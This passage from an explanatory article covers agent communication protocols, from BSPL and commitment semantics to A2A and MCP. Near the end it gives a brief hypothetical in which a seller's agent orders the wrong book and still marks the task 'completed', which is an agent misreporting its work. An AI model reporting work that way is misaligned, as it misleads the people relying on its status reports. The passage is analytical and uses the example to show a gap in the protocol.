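Tirore and colleagues added a restriction that excludes such cases, and a computer checked their proof of the repaired theorem. They also proved that messages still match what their receivers expect, but left freedom from deadlock in the repaired system for future work. The counterexample doesn't affect most later versions of the theory, which give each pair of roles private channels. Those versions are now the safer basis for guaranteeing freedom from deadlock.

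### The rigidity objection

Customers usually eat before paying at a restaurant, but pay before eating at a drive-through. A state machine for buying a meal that allowed only one sequence would classify customers who followed the other as violators.

The order of paying and eating matters only if someone is entitled to a particular order, and a list of permitted sequences doesn't show whether anyone is. Often nobody minds a different order. A restaurant is entitled only to payment by the end of the meal, so a diner who pays before the main course arrives wrongs no one. A drive-through has a right to payment first, because a driver could leave with the food, but it may waive that right for a regular customer who is still looking for a wallet.

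Chopra and Singh make the same objection to the purchase protocol, which rejects Alice's early payment. A designer could add paths to the machine that also let a customer pay on receiving the offer or just after accepting it. But they argue that this makes agents harder to build and protocols harder to maintain, and that any selection of paths is still arbitrary.

The state machines also grow quickly when actions can happen in any order. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) notes that allowing payment and delivery in either order takes two intermediate states, "paid but not delivered" and "delivered but not paid". In general, the machine needs a state for every combination of completed actions, so n actions take 2ⁿ states, and ten actions take 1,024. As an alternative, the paper suggests writing a separate protocol for each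 order and having the agents agree beforehand on which to use.

Singh and Chopra go further in *Programming Multiagent Systems without Programming Agents*, arguing that applications need very few ordering rules. Even an acceptance need not follow an offer. Alice's agent could announce that it will pay $12 if the book arrives, and EBook could send the book. The drive-through is a harder case, but the business could publish its rule as a promise to hand over the food once the customer has paid. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) takes a middle position by letting agents commit explicitly to doing things in a particular order.

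A strict protocol still has an advantage, because its fixed order lets both builders know which messages to prepare for at each point. EBook may welcome an early payment, but if its builder wrote no code for a payment before delivery, the money could go unrecorded.

Work on session types has relaxed the order of messages in some cases. *Asynchronous Global Protocols, Precisely* (Pischke and Yoshida, 2025) studies a relation that lets a builder swap two actions in one component while the whole system stays compatible. For example, a buyer's program could be changed to pay before it receives the goods instead of after, because the payment can wait in a queue until the seller's program is ready to read it. The relation allows a swap only if it is safe for the other programs, regardless of whether anyone is entitled to the original order.

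### BSPL: ordering by information

Some order is unavoidable, because EBook can't ship a book before it knows which book Alice wants. The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), which Munindar Singh introduced in 2011, keeps only this kind of order. *Tosca* (2017) explains that in BSPL the order of messages follows from constraints on the information they carry, so the designer doesn't write a sequence.

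Every BSPL message has parameters, such as an item or a price, and the designer marks each parameter in one of three ways:

- "in" means that the sender must already know the value, from a message that it has sent or received;
- "out" means that the sender must not know a value yet, and sets one by sending the message; and
- "nil" means that the sender must not know a value, and the message doesn't set one.

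One or more parameters serve as a key that identifies a transaction. An order number is a typical key. Within one transaction, each parameter can have only one value, and that value never changes.

*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) uses BSPL's approach for a purchase in which payment and shipment can happen in any order. A specification for it needs only three messages:

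```
Flexible Purchase
roles Buyer, Seller
parameters out ID key, out item, out status, out paid

Buyer → Seller: Request  [out ID key, out item]
Seller → Buyer: Shipment [in ID key, in item, out status]
Buyer → Seller: Payment  [in ID key, in item, out paid]
```

At the start, neither agent knows any values. Alice's agent can't send Payment, because it has no ID or item to put in it. It can send Request, which sets the ID to, say, 17 and the item to *Brave New World*. Alice's agent then knows both values and may pay immediately. EBook's agent learns them when the request arrives, so it may then ship the book. Alice's agent can pay before or after the book arrives, or the payment and the book can cross on the way. The run is complete when all four parameters have values.

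The rules still exclude some behaviour. EBook's agent can't ship order 18 if nobody has requested it. Alice's agent can't make a second, different payment for order 17, because "paid" already has a value. It can start another purchase at any time by choosing a new ID, and the two purchases don't interfere. The messages can arrive in any order, and a duplicate adds no information, so the protocol works over networks that lose, repeat or reorder messages.

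A designer can also use parameters to force a choice. If Accept and Reject both have an "out" parameter called "done", a buyer that sends one of them sets "done" and can no longer send the other.

Programmers can use *Kiko* (2023), a programming model for BSPL, to build these rules into an agent. Kiko works out which messages the agent can legally send given its current knowledge, and the programmer writes decision makers that choose among them. One decision maker might pay at once to claim a tax deduction, and another might wait for the book.

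BSPL becomes harder to use when two agents can act at the same moment. Suppose a buyer can cancel an order, a seller can ship it, and each message sets a parameter called "outcome". Neither agent has seen a value for "outcome", so both may send their messages, and the order ends up both cancelled and shipped. The designer has to notice this and add messages that settle who goes first.

### What Langshaw changes

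*Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) addresses this difficulty with a language named after J. L. Austin, whose middle name was Langshaw. The designer specifies actions, such as quoting or accepting, and a compiler works out the messages. The language has three main constructs.

"Sayso" specifies who may set a piece of information and whose choice takes priority. In the sample purchase, both buyer and seller may set the item and the price, but the buyer has priority on the item and the seller on the price. If both try to set the item at the same moment, only the buyer's action takes effect. If each tries to set both the item and the price, both actions fail because each agent has priority on only one of them.

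"Nono" marks two actions as incompatible, such as rejecting an offer and delivering the goods. "Nogo" only bars one action from following another. For example, once the buyer has rejected the offer, the seller may no longer instruct the shipper, but an earlier instruction stands.

Singh and colleagues also built a program that checks a protocol for safety and liveness. Safety here means that two agents can't perform incompatible actions, and liveness means that every run reaches one of its intended endings. In the sample purchase, the intended endings are rejection and delivery.

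The demonstration of the safety check deletes the line that makes accepting and rejecting incompatible. The buyer can then accept, the seller can instruct the shipper, and the buyer can reject just as the shipper delivers. The checker detects this fault. On a laptop, checking liveness took about half a second for the sound protocol and less than a second for the faulty one.

The compiler then translates the protocol into BSPL, so that agents can carry it out by sending messages over an ordinary network. It turns priority into a transfer of authority. The buyer either sets the item or sends the seller a message that allows the seller to set it, so they can't both set it. Singh and colleagues proved that every run of the translated protocol corresponds to a run of the original. They recommend writing the agents with Kiko.

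Langshaw therefore replaces many decisions about message order with decisions about authority, which a buyer and a seller may find easier to discuss. But its checker examines only the protocol, not the agents' programs. Session types can be used to verify that a program follows its protocol, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little work on this for information-based protocols like Langshaw's.

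BSPL and Langshaw also specify what agents may do but not what they must do. In Flexible Purchase, Alice's agent may pay at any time after its request. If the book arrives and the agent never pays, every message in the record is still legal, and the run remains incomplete.

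## Judging an agent by the commitments it makes in public

The social view of agent communication keeps track of what each party has committed to do for the other. On this view, a message is a public act that changes those commitments, and an agent complies by fulfilling them. If Alice's agent receives the book and never pays, EBook has good reason to complain because the agent hasn't met its commitment to pay. A rule about the order of messages doesn't explain why that complaint is justified.

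As with the bidder at Sotheby's, the sender's state of mind doesn't matter. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* gives the example of an online shop, where clicking "submit" authorises a charge to the customer's card, whatever the customer believed or intended.

Singh wants the definition of a message to be formal, so that builders at different companies can work from it, and declarative, so that it states what must come about but not how. It should also be verifiable and meaningful. Outsiders can't verify definitions based on belief, and state machines don't capture meaning because they treat messages as arbitrary tokens. Renaming "offer" and "accept" to "X" and "Y" in the earlier state machine wouldn't change its verdicts.

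Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti developed a similar account, with more emphasis on the institutions in which agents communicate. By 2011 the general idea had wide support among specialists. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2011), nine researchers, including Chopra and Artikis, debated the future of the field. They all agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts and that commitment is an important one, but disagreed about how much it can explain.

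### Commitments and the operations on them

A commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. For example, C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW) means that EBook is committed to supplying Alice with *Brave New World* (BNW) if she pays $12.

Singh and Chopra give two rules for how commitments change. Here x is the debtor, y the creditor, r the antecedent and u the consequent:

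- Detach: C(x, y, r, u) ∧ r → C(x, y, ⊤, u)
- Discharge: u → ¬C(x, y, r, u)

The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds. Under the first rule, EBook owes Alice the book unconditionally once she has paid. Under the second, EBook's commitment ends once she has the book, whether or not she has paid.

Agents can change commitments in other ways. *Agents for Process Coherence in Virtual Enterprises* (Jain, Aparicio and Singh, 1999) lists six operations on commitments and who may perform each. The "context", which is the organisation within which the parties deal, such as an online marketplace, may perform some of them. It witnesses commitments and settles disputes about them.

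| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | Debtor or context | EBook offers the book for $12 |
| Discharge | The debtor satisfies the commitment | Debtor | EBook supplies the book |
| Cancel | The debtor gives the commitment up | Debtor | EBook withdraws its offer |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything | Creditor or context | Alice turns the offer down |
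| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | Debtor or context | EBook passes the order to a wholesaler |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | Creditor or context | Alice has the book go to her brother |

Commitments would be worthless if debtors could cancel them at will. Jain and colleagues therefore limit cancellation with metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. In their example, a vendor has agreed to supply a valve that the manufacturer then discontinues. The vendor may cancel that commitment but must then commit to supplying a better valve at the same price.

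*Modeling Healthcare Processes Using Commitments* (Telang, Kalia and Singh, 2015) describes the resulting life cycle. A commitment is conditional until its antecedent holds, and detached afterwards. In either state, it is satisfied as soon as its consequent holds. If the time allowed for the antecedent runs out first, the commitment expires and nobody is at fault. Cancelling a conditional commitment also ends it without a violation. Once the commitment is detached, it is violated if it is cancelled or if the debtor lets the time allowed for the consequent run out.

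### Promises and claims

EBook's offer creates a practical commitment, a commitment to bring something about. In a dialectical commitment, an agent claims that something is true. Singh and Chopra point out that the two differ even when both concern the future. For example, someone who claims that the postman will ring twice need not commit to making sure that he does.

"*Brave New World* is in stock" is a claim of this kind. FIPA's definition of "inform" requires the speaker to believe the claim, while under the social view the speaker is committed to its being true. In *Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments*, El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues give the example of a merchant that tells a customer a shipment will arrive on Monday. If Monday passes without a delivery, the customer can't find out whether the merchant believed what it said, but can see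 that nothing arrived. Under the social view, that is enough to show that the merchant broke its commitment.

In Singh's account, an agent that informs another of something takes on three commitments: that the content is true, that the agent believes it, and that it has reason to know it. The second is a commitment to sincerity. The agent makes it publicly, but its beliefs are private, so the receiver usually can't check it. The receiver can still challenge it if the agent contradicts itself soon afterwards.

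Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, who took part in the 2011 debate, doubt that assertions create commitments. They accept that what an agent asserts ought to be true, but compare this with saying that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes. In both cases, they argue, "ought" describes what one would expect if all is well, and nobody has taken on an obligation. Singh replied that they had considered only practical commitments, and that dialectical ones can represent the force of the convention that assertions ought to be true. The difference is small in a purchase, because Alice can object under either account when the book turns out not to be in stock. But only Singh's account treats the false statement as a breach of EBook's commitment to her.

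### Alice's purchase, commitment by commitment

Singh and Chopra define the messages of a purchase protocol by their effects:

| Message | Effect |
|---|---|
| EBook: offer | Creates C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW) |
| Alice: accept | Creates C(Alice, EBook, BNW, $12) |
| Alice: reject | Releases EBook from C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW) |
| EBook: deliver | Makes BNW true |
| Alice: pay | Makes $12 true |

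They abbreviate the commitments that can arise as follows:

- c_B is C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW): EBook will supply the book if Alice pays.
- c_A is C(Alice, EBook, BNW, $12): Alice will pay if EBook supplies the book.
- c_UB is C(EBook, Alice, ⊤, BNW): EBook owes the book unconditionally.
- c_UA is C(Alice, EBook, ⊤, $12): Alice owes the money unconditionally.

Suppose first that Alice pays before the book arrives. The table shows the commitments in force after each message.

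| Message | What EBook owes | What Alice owes |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | c_B | nothing |
| Accept | c_B | c_A |
| Pay | c_UB | nothing |
| Deliver | nothing | nothing |

The payment is the antecedent of c_B, so by the detach rule EBook is now unconditionally committed to delivering the book (c_UB). The payment is also the consequent of c_A, so by the discharge rule Alice's commitment ends, even though its antecedent, the delivery of the book, hasn't happened yet. When EBook delivers the book, c_UB is discharged too.

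Now suppose that EBook delivers first.

| Message | What EBook owes | What Alice owes |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | c_B | nothing |
| Accept | c_B | c_A |
| Deliver | nothing | c_UA |
| Pay | nothing | nothing |

This time the delivery discharges c_B and detaches c_A. Alice owes $12 unconditionally until she pays.

Both runs end with nothing owed, so both agents have complied. The protocol does not specify whether payment or delivery comes first. The runs differ only in who carries the risk between the third and fourth messages, which is Alice in the first run and EBook in the second.

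The same rules cover runs that nobody has written down. If Alice skips the acceptance and pays as soon as she receives the offer, c_B detaches and EBook owes her the book. If EBook ships the book before she accepts, it has discharged its own commitment, but Alice owes nothing because she has promised nothing. If she accepts later, the antecedent of c_A already holds, so she owes the $12 immediately.

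This small protocol has a weakness. After Alice accepts, but before either side acts, both commitments are still conditional, so under the life cycle that Telang and colleagues describe, EBook could withdraw without violating anything. Most people would say that the deal was already closed. A designer who agrees has to add a metacommitment against withdrawing or define the offer differently.

### Compliance as the discharge of commitments

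Singh and Chopra call an agent compliant if it discharges its commitments, however it does so. The early payment that violated the state machine is therefore acceptable under this definition.

It also allows payment through a third party. The consequent of Alice's commitment is that EBook receives $12, so a transfer from her brother discharges it just as one from her would. She may also delegate the commitment to her brother, making him the debtor. If he then fails to pay, whether she still owes the money depends on the form of delegation. In the definition of Jain and colleagues, the new debtor replaces the old one. In *Comma*, Telang and Singh (2012) use an outsourcing pattern in which the contractor takes on a new commitment to the client while the original one stays in force. Both end when the contractor does the work. This is safer for the client, because it can still turn to the company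 it hired if the contractor fails.

Commitments can accommodate other unscripted conduct in the same way. A protocol might specify that returning goods unopened releases the buyer from the commitment to pay. In a medical example from Telang and colleagues, a physician has committed to treating a patient if the insurer approves. If the physician begins treatment before the approval arrives, perhaps because the patient is in danger, the physician violates any protocol that fixes the order of messages. In their terms, the physician is out of technical compliance but still in business compliance.

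Jamal Bentahar objected in the 2011 debate that this covers only part of compliance. An agent can discharge its commitments by unauthorised means, or break rules that it never committed to. If Alice's agent pays EBook with a stolen card, the $12 still arrives and discharges the commitment in the table. Singh holds that an agent joins a community by committing to its conventions, and in Jain and colleagues' approach, agents take on a set of commitments when they adopt a role. A marketplace could therefore make "pay only with your own money" a commitment of every customer. This would answer Bentahar's objection, but only for rules that somebody thought to include.

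The message table has a related problem, because once EBook sends "deliver" to inform Alice that the book has been delivered, the protocol treats the delivery as a fact. If EBook sends the message without shipping anything, the protocol still counts its practical commitment as fulfilled. Singh's account of "inform" supplies a remedy, since the false message breaks EBook's dialectical commitment to the truth of what it said, but somebody still has to establish that no book arrived.

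### Payment by cheque as a kind of payment

Designers can also use commitments to compare protocols. One protocol refines another, making it more specific, if it generates only runs that the other allows. Designers would like to take these more specific versions from a library instead of starting from scratch.

Singh and Chopra use payment by cheque as their example. In a simple payment protocol, the payer transfers funds to the payee. With a cheque, the payer sends the payee a piece of paper, and the payee deposits it at a bank, which presents it to the payer's bank. The payer's bank sends the funds to the payee's bank, which makes them available to the payee.

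People regard a cheque as a way of paying, but comparing its steps with those of a direct payment would not show that it is one. The cheque protocol adds two banks and several messages, and it omits the direct transfer, which was the only step in the original protocol. Singh and Chopra instead compare the commitments at critical points. In both protocols, the payer starts out owing money and ends up owing none. The extra steps don't matter, because the payer's debt to the payee persists until the funds arrive, even if the cheque bounces.

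Refinement doesn't guarantee that an agent built for the cheque protocol can replace one built for the simple protocol. A merchant's agent might treat the cleared cheque as the customer's receipt, while a customer's agent built for the original protocol waits for a separate one. Singh and Chopra therefore check separately for compatibility, which is whether the roles of one protocol can stand in for those of another. They define these properties informally. Earlier work by Ashok Mallya and Singh was mathematical but applied to sets of runs, not directly to the protocol specifications that a library would hold.

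### Who decides what a message counts as

EBook's offer binds it only because of a convention that offers are binding. If Alice and EBook follow different conventions, they will disagree about what each owes, however carefully they track their commitments.

Fornara and Colombetti attribute the convention to institutions, which define what each message counts as and who has the power to send it with effect. "The auction is open" opens an auction if the auctioneer says it, but not if a bidder does. Fornara and Colombetti acknowledge that much remains unsettled, such as what happens when two institutions regulate the same act.

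Singh leaves each community of users to define its own message types and advises researchers to stop looking for a universal list. Even a price quote has more meanings than the two described earlier. In an auction, it may give the last bid and also carry a promise of precedence to anyone who bids higher. Singh proposes standard operations for adding, specialising and generalising message types. For example, a group that shares equipment could define "sublease" as assigning the right to use a resource, then define "sublease a durable resource" as the same act plus a commitment to return it.

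This division of labour is reasonable, but it limits how widely each definition applies, because an agent from outside the community has to learn its conventions first. It also assumes that a community can agree. A large marketplace can impose definitions on its sellers, but no one has that authority over two companies that meet for the first time.

Jones and Artikis raise a deeper objection. They think that convention makes communication possible, and do not see how commitment could explain convention. Fornara and Colombetti reply that the two work together, since conventions determine which commitments a message creates. On that reading, commitments describe a convention's effects and don't need to explain its origin.

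### Deadlines

Under the message table, Alice could keep the book for ten years and keep saying that she will pay. The commitment c_UA would remain in force, but she would never have violated it.

Telang and colleagues recommend writing time limits into the antecedent and the consequent. A physician would commit to providing treatment within two business days of the insurer's approval, instead of simply to providing it. Each condition then becomes definitely true or definitely false at a known time. Alice's commitment might become:

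C(Alice, EBook, BNW arrives by 10 May, $12 arrives no later than 7 days after BNW)

If the book hasn't arrived by 10 May, the commitment expires and Alice owes nothing. If it arrives on 8 May and she hasn't paid EBook by the end of 15 May, she has violated the commitment. The wording "no later than 7 days after" still allows her to pay before the book arrives, whereas "in the 7 days after" would require delivery to come first, which is the kind of rigid order that commitments were supposed to avoid.

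A strict deadline also means that late payment can't satisfy the commitment, so a designer who wants to allow for lateness has to specify what happens next. In a supply-chain example from Jain and colleagues, an assembly plant orders valves that don't arrive on time. The plant sends a reminder, receives the valves and pays for them, minus a late fee.

### What commitments leave to the agents

Frank Dignum, another participant in the 2011 debate, argued that commitments shift the difficulty without resolving it. Anyone can work out from the messages what Alice owes, but this doesn't determine what her agent will do, because nobody has defined how an agent's commitments relate to its behaviour. Chopra answered that commitments are meant to record expectations, not determine behaviour. An agent that fails to meet an expectation is noncompliant. Whether it does so depends on its private policy,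 and any penalty is a separate matter.

Chopra's reply is consistent with the aim of leaving agents autonomous. It also means that a commitment protocol guarantees less than a session type, which establishes what programs will do if they pass the check. EBook learns from the protocol exactly what it could complain about, but needs some other reason to expect payment.

Dignum also questioned whether a flexible language is always worth the extra work. Agents can follow a fixed script without sharing much understanding of its messages. With a flexible language, builders must define every message in terms of commitments, and agents must reason about those commitments. He thought this worthwhile in open, changing systems but not everywhere. Jain and colleagues expected part of the work to be small, because companies already store most of the relevant commitments in their databases of pending orders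 and unpaid bills.

### Foreign exchange

The currency market is a larger test. A "taker" who wants to trade asks a "maker" for a price. TWIST, an industry group of treasurers, banks and system suppliers, had described the standard ways of doing this in prose and sequence diagrams. *Engineering Foreign Exchange Processes via Commitment Protocols* (Desai, Chopra and colleagues, 2007) rewrote the descriptions in terms of commitments. Two of the paper's five authors held posts at TWIST.

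In one of the simplest processes, the maker quotes a price, the taker accepts it and the maker acknowledges the acceptance. Desai and colleagues found six plausible readings of these three messages. All six end with both parties committed to pay, but they reach that result by different steps. The acknowledgement creates a commitment in three readings and changes nothing in the other three.

Under one reading, the quote binds the maker to trade if the taker accepts. Under another, the quote is only indicative, and the maker isn't bound until it acknowledges the acceptance. If the exchange rate moves just after the taker accepts, the maker can still back out under the second reading, even though the taker is already committed. Two banks using different readings could exchange identical messages for months and discover the difference only on a volatile day.

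Four of the readings use nested commitments, in which one commitment is about making another. In one, a maker that gives a quote commits to making a commitment to pay if the taker makes one. Desai and colleagues favour nesting because each party can then delegate its commitment to pay to a bank. Nesting could also fix the problem in Alice's purchase. If EBook's offer were a commitment to commit once Alice commits, her acceptance would detach it, and EBook could no longer withdraw without violating it.

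The exercise also showed that the TWIST documents did not clearly specify whether there is a deal if the maker cancels a quote while the taker's acceptance is on its way, or whether the taker's message "nothing done" ends the conversation or rejects only one quote. Desai and colleagues say that their method uncovers such questions but may not answer them. They also used a program to search the formal specification for faults, such as a state in which one party owes money unconditionally and the other has neither promised nor done anything in return.

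Twelve core protocols were enough to specify the 28 TWIST processes. For example, when a trading exchange sits between a taker and several makers, the process consists of two copies of the basic protocol, with the exchange as maker in one and taker in the other. The designer adds rules to connect the copies. One rule requires the exchange to pass on the maker's price unchanged. Without it, the exchange could alter the gap between the buying and selling prices, and the TWIST text was ambiguous about whether this was allowed.

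Desai and colleagues answer the objection that formal specification takes too much effort by saying that it replaces the explanatory prose as well as the diagrams. However, they did not measure the effort, and the exercise concerned documents, not live trading. It shows that experienced designers had left important meanings open, but not how often this caused a trade to fail.

### Experiments with the Comma method

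In a controlled study, Telang and Singh compared the effort required by two methods: Comma, which designs interactions between companies from a library of commitment patterns, and the method recommended by RosettaNet, a consortium that sets standards for supply chains. They explain in *Abstracting and Applying Business Modeling Patterns from RosettaNet* that the RosettaNet standard defines more than 100 interfaces for exchanging business documents but not what the exchanges mean in business terms.

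The subjects were 34 computer science graduate students, divided into two groups of similar skill. In the first exercise, both groups modelled a company that sells medical equipment and outsources its manufacturing and shipping. One group used Comma and the other used RosettaNet. Each student produced a model of the business and a set of message diagrams. Experts judged the quality of the results, and the students logged their own hours.

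| First exercise | Comma | RosettaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models that cover the whole scenario | 93% | 77% |
| Models with nothing irrelevant in them | 87% | 44% |
| Models whose diagrams omit no necessary condition | 81% | 33% |
| Median number of blocks offering alternatives | 6 | 4 |
| Median hours to build the model | 6.7 | 10 |
| Median hours to draw the diagrams | 6 | 5.5 |

One result is relevant to Alice's purchase. Almost all the students who used RosettaNet required the customer to pay after the equipment had shipped, although the scenario didn't call for that sequence. Many of those who used Comma let the customer pay before or after shipment.

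The time saved in building the first model was statistically significant (p = 0.046). In the second exercise, students modified a finished model to include a reseller, and they were significantly faster with RosettaNet, taking a median of 4 hours against 6.6 with Comma (p = 0.026). Telang and Singh attribute this mainly to the form of the models, since students could edit a RosettaNet model as a text list but had to redraw a Comma model by hand in a general drawing program. The other four time comparisons showed no significant difference. Telang and Singh reported no significance tests for quality, and the gap in coverage amounts to two or three students, since each group had at most 17.

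Two later studies compared Comma with other methods. In the first, *Engineering Service Engagements via Commitments*, Telang, Kalia and Singh had 39 graduate students model a purchase with ordinary sequence diagrams and then with Comma. The Comma models had a median of eight blocks offering choices or parallel steps, compared with five in the sequence diagrams, and the students found Comma easier. Both differences were significant. The median time fell from 240 minutes to 140, but the difference in mean times was not significant (p = 0.196). Every student used Comma second, and so already knew the scenario. The researchers assumed that the order didn't matter, since the two kinds of model share no elements.

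The 2015 healthcare study dealt with this problem by having half of its 47 subjects use Comma first. The subjects modelled breast cancer diagnosis, and the alternative method used messages from HL7, a leading standard for medical data. Comma did better on flexibility and on objective measures of quality, but the differences were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

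The most consistent finding is that people who start from commitments design more flexible interactions. Part of this flexibility may come from Comma's pattern library, which includes ready-made diagrams that already offer alternatives. The subjects in the first two studies were graduate students, although the method was intended for business analysts. All three studies assessed designs on paper and did not test whether agents built from those designs would comply more often or work together better.

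Evidence for other commitment-based methods is weaker. *Engineering Commitment-based Business Protocols with the 2CL Method* presents a method with tools that warn designers of ways participants might break their commitments. The researchers evaluated the method by explaining it to volunteers and then interviewing them.

### Use in industry

Researchers have applied commitments to car insurance claims, foreign exchange and RosettaNet's interfaces. But Chopra and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that practitioners still specified dealings between companies as workflows or sequences of messages. They blamed a lack of tools. No software supported instructions such as "create this commitment" or "delegate it", so programmers had to fall back on sending and receiving messages.

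*Tosca* later supplied part of what was missing, a technique that automatically generates a BSPL-style protocol from the commitments a designer specifies. The designer no longer has to work out the messages by hand, but somebody still has to decide what each party owes and write it down in a formal language.

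## Leaving the meaning of messages to language models

Before agents can use commitments, somebody has to define every message in a formal language. Under the most recent view, this step is unnecessary. Standards specify only how agents find each other, exchange messages and keep track of a piece of work. The content can be ordinary language, which each agent's language model interprets. In Petrova and colleagues' account, the work of defining meaning moved from the agent platforms of the FIPA era to the labelled data of the Semantic Web, and then to the models. They argue that each generation's failures follow from where it placed that work.

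The approach makes agents quick to connect. According to A2A Protocol, developers used to write custom code for every new pair of agents built on different frameworks. Eon, a cloud data company, describes a shorter procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. A customer's administrator gives Eon's assistant, Buzz, the address of another agent and the credentials to use it, and Buzz can then pass questions to that agent without Eon having to release new code.

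Language models also handle varied wording. In the earlier example, a merchant's agent ignored a question about a warranty because its protocol contained no such message. An agent that runs on a language model can read and answer an unforeseen question like this. The designers of the belief-based languages had hoped to achieve this with logic.

Companies can also keep their agents' inner workings secret, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists opaque execution among its guiding principles. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), Xiong, Liu and colleagues agree that opacity preserves each builder's freedom, but point out that it also makes debugging a failure, verifying what an agent did and deciding who is liable harder.

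### One purchase over A2A

Suppose Alice's agent asks EBook's agent to order one paperback copy of *Brave New World* for at most $12. Under version 1.0 of A2A, it starts by fetching EBook's Agent Card, a file that an A2A agent publishes at a fixed path on its own website. pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the documentation of A2A's library for the Go programming language, lists the fields of the card. EBook might fill in the main ones like this:

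| Field | EBook's entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Sells new and second-hand books |
| Skills | "Order a book", with the example "Send me the cheapest copy of *Dune*" |
| Supported interfaces | Three addresses, each with a message format and an A2A version |
| Capabilities | Live updates, but no push notifications |
| Security schemes | How a customer's agent must log in |

The skills on an agent's card are written in prose, and a language model reads them to decide whether EBook's agent is suitable for the job. Eon builds its routing instructions directly from these skills, so an agent's description of itself determines when Buzz uses it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for builders, calls the examples on a card closer to product copy than to documentation. EBook therefore has a reason to choose its examples as carefully as it would an advertisement.

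EBook lists its interfaces in order of preference, and Alice's agent then chooses the first one it can use. A2A defines three ways of formatting and carrying messages (JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON) and requires them to offer the same functions, so the choice affects convenience but not what the agents can do.

Every request must also carry a version header, in this case "A2A-Version: 1.0". If the header is missing, EBook's agent must assume version 0.3.

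Alice's agent can now send its order as a message. EBook's agent may answer a simple question with another message, but for work that takes time it creates a task with an identifier and reports the task's state. Version 1.0 defines nine task states.

| State | Type | Meaning for Alice's order |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | EBook's agent has received the order |
| Working | Active | It is looking for a copy |
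| Input required | Interrupted | It needs to know which edition Alice wants |
| Auth required | Interrupted | It needs Alice's agent to authenticate |
| Completed | Terminal | It reports that it has finished successfully |
| Failed | Terminal | It reports that it has stopped because of an error |
| Canceled | Terminal | The order ended early because of a cancellation |
| Rejected | Terminal | It has decided not to carry out the order |
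| Unspecified | Placeholder | The program has not set a state |

The "rejected" state gives an autonomous agent a standard way to refuse a task. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, an agent may use this state when it first receives the task, or later if it finds that it can't or won't continue.

If EBook's agent asks which edition Alice wants, her agent replies with a message that carries the same task identifier, and the work resumes. Meanwhile, Alice's agent can check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for live updates or, if the card offers it, have updates sent to its own address. When the task is complete, EBook's agent returns the result as an artifact, such as a confirmation with the title, price and order number.

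The specification is inconsistent about how long Alice's agent has to wait. One passage requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately. Another requires it to wait until the task ends or needs something from the client, unless the client asks otherwise. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and notes that it surprises almost everyone building their first client. An agent that expects an immediate answer may give up on a long task that is going well.

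### Errors that A2A names and failures that it misses

The specification names nine errors of its own, in addition to the usual ones for bad logins and malformed requests.

| What goes wrong | Error |
|---|---|
| The client uses a version that the interface doesn't support | VersionNotSupportedError |
| The client refers to a task that doesn't exist | TaskNotFoundError |
| The client tries to cancel a finished task | TaskNotCancelableError |
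| The client sends another message to a finished task | UnsupportedOperationError |
| The client asks for push notifications that the card doesn't offer | PushNotificationNotSupportedError |
| The client sends a type of file that the agent can't handle | ContentTypeNotSupportedError |
| The client doesn't declare support for an extension that the card requires | ExtensionSupportRequiredError |
| The client asks for a more detailed card that the agent hasn't set up | ExtendedAgentCardNotConfiguredError |
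| The agent sends a status update before the task it belongs to | InvalidAgentResponseError |

All of these concern the form or timing of messages. A2A therefore belongs with the approaches that judge agents by the order of their messages, but its rules govern how a task is handled, not the purchase itself. None of its core objects (cards, tasks, messages and artifacts) represents an offer, an acceptance or a payment.

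Suppose EBook's agent orders *Brave New World Revisited*, a book of Aldous Huxley's essays on the themes of *Brave New World*. It attaches a confirmation and marks the task as completed. This causes no error, because EBook's agent sets the state itself and a task is allowed to move from "working" to "completed".

A worse difficulty arises if both agents are honest but understand the order differently. EBook's agent may report the task as complete once it has placed the order, while Alice's agent takes that to mean the book has arrived. They may also differ on whether the $12 limit includes postage. A good language model will often guess correctly, and it can ask if it notices the ambiguity. But neither model can see how the other interprets the words, so two agents can finish a task without discovering that they meant different things. The banks that interpreted identical messages differently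 had the same problem, even though they, unlike these agents, had standard documents to consult.

The specification warns that a client may miss status messages if it loses its connection, and forbids relying on messages to deliver anything critical. The agent doing the work also decides which messages to keep in the task's history. If EBook's agent mentions in a status message that only a damaged copy is left, Alice's agent may never see the warning, and may not find it in the history later.

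### How MCP differs

MCP connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server offers functions the agent can call, documents it can read, and prompt templates. Alice's agent might use MCP to check her calendar or bank balance, and A2A to deal with EBook's agent.

Eon uses both MCP and A2A, and chooses between them based on who determines what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows from a database, which the caller has to interpret. An agent reached through A2A chooses which tables to combine and what a term such as "active customer" covers, then returns an answer. This saves the caller effort, but the caller has to accept the other agent's interpretation.

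The boundary is not strict, because a developer can wrap a whole agent as a single MCP tool. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* by building the same system twice. A coordinating agent asked a second agent to turn a written description, such as one of a library with books and authors, into a formal data model. A third agent checked the model's syntax, and a fourth checked whether the model matched the description. If either found a fault, the coordinator sent the feedback to the second agent for another attempt. The researchers validated both versions with 30 prompts.

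| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination mechanism used | 4 | 10 |
| Steps in one delegation | 2 | 6 |
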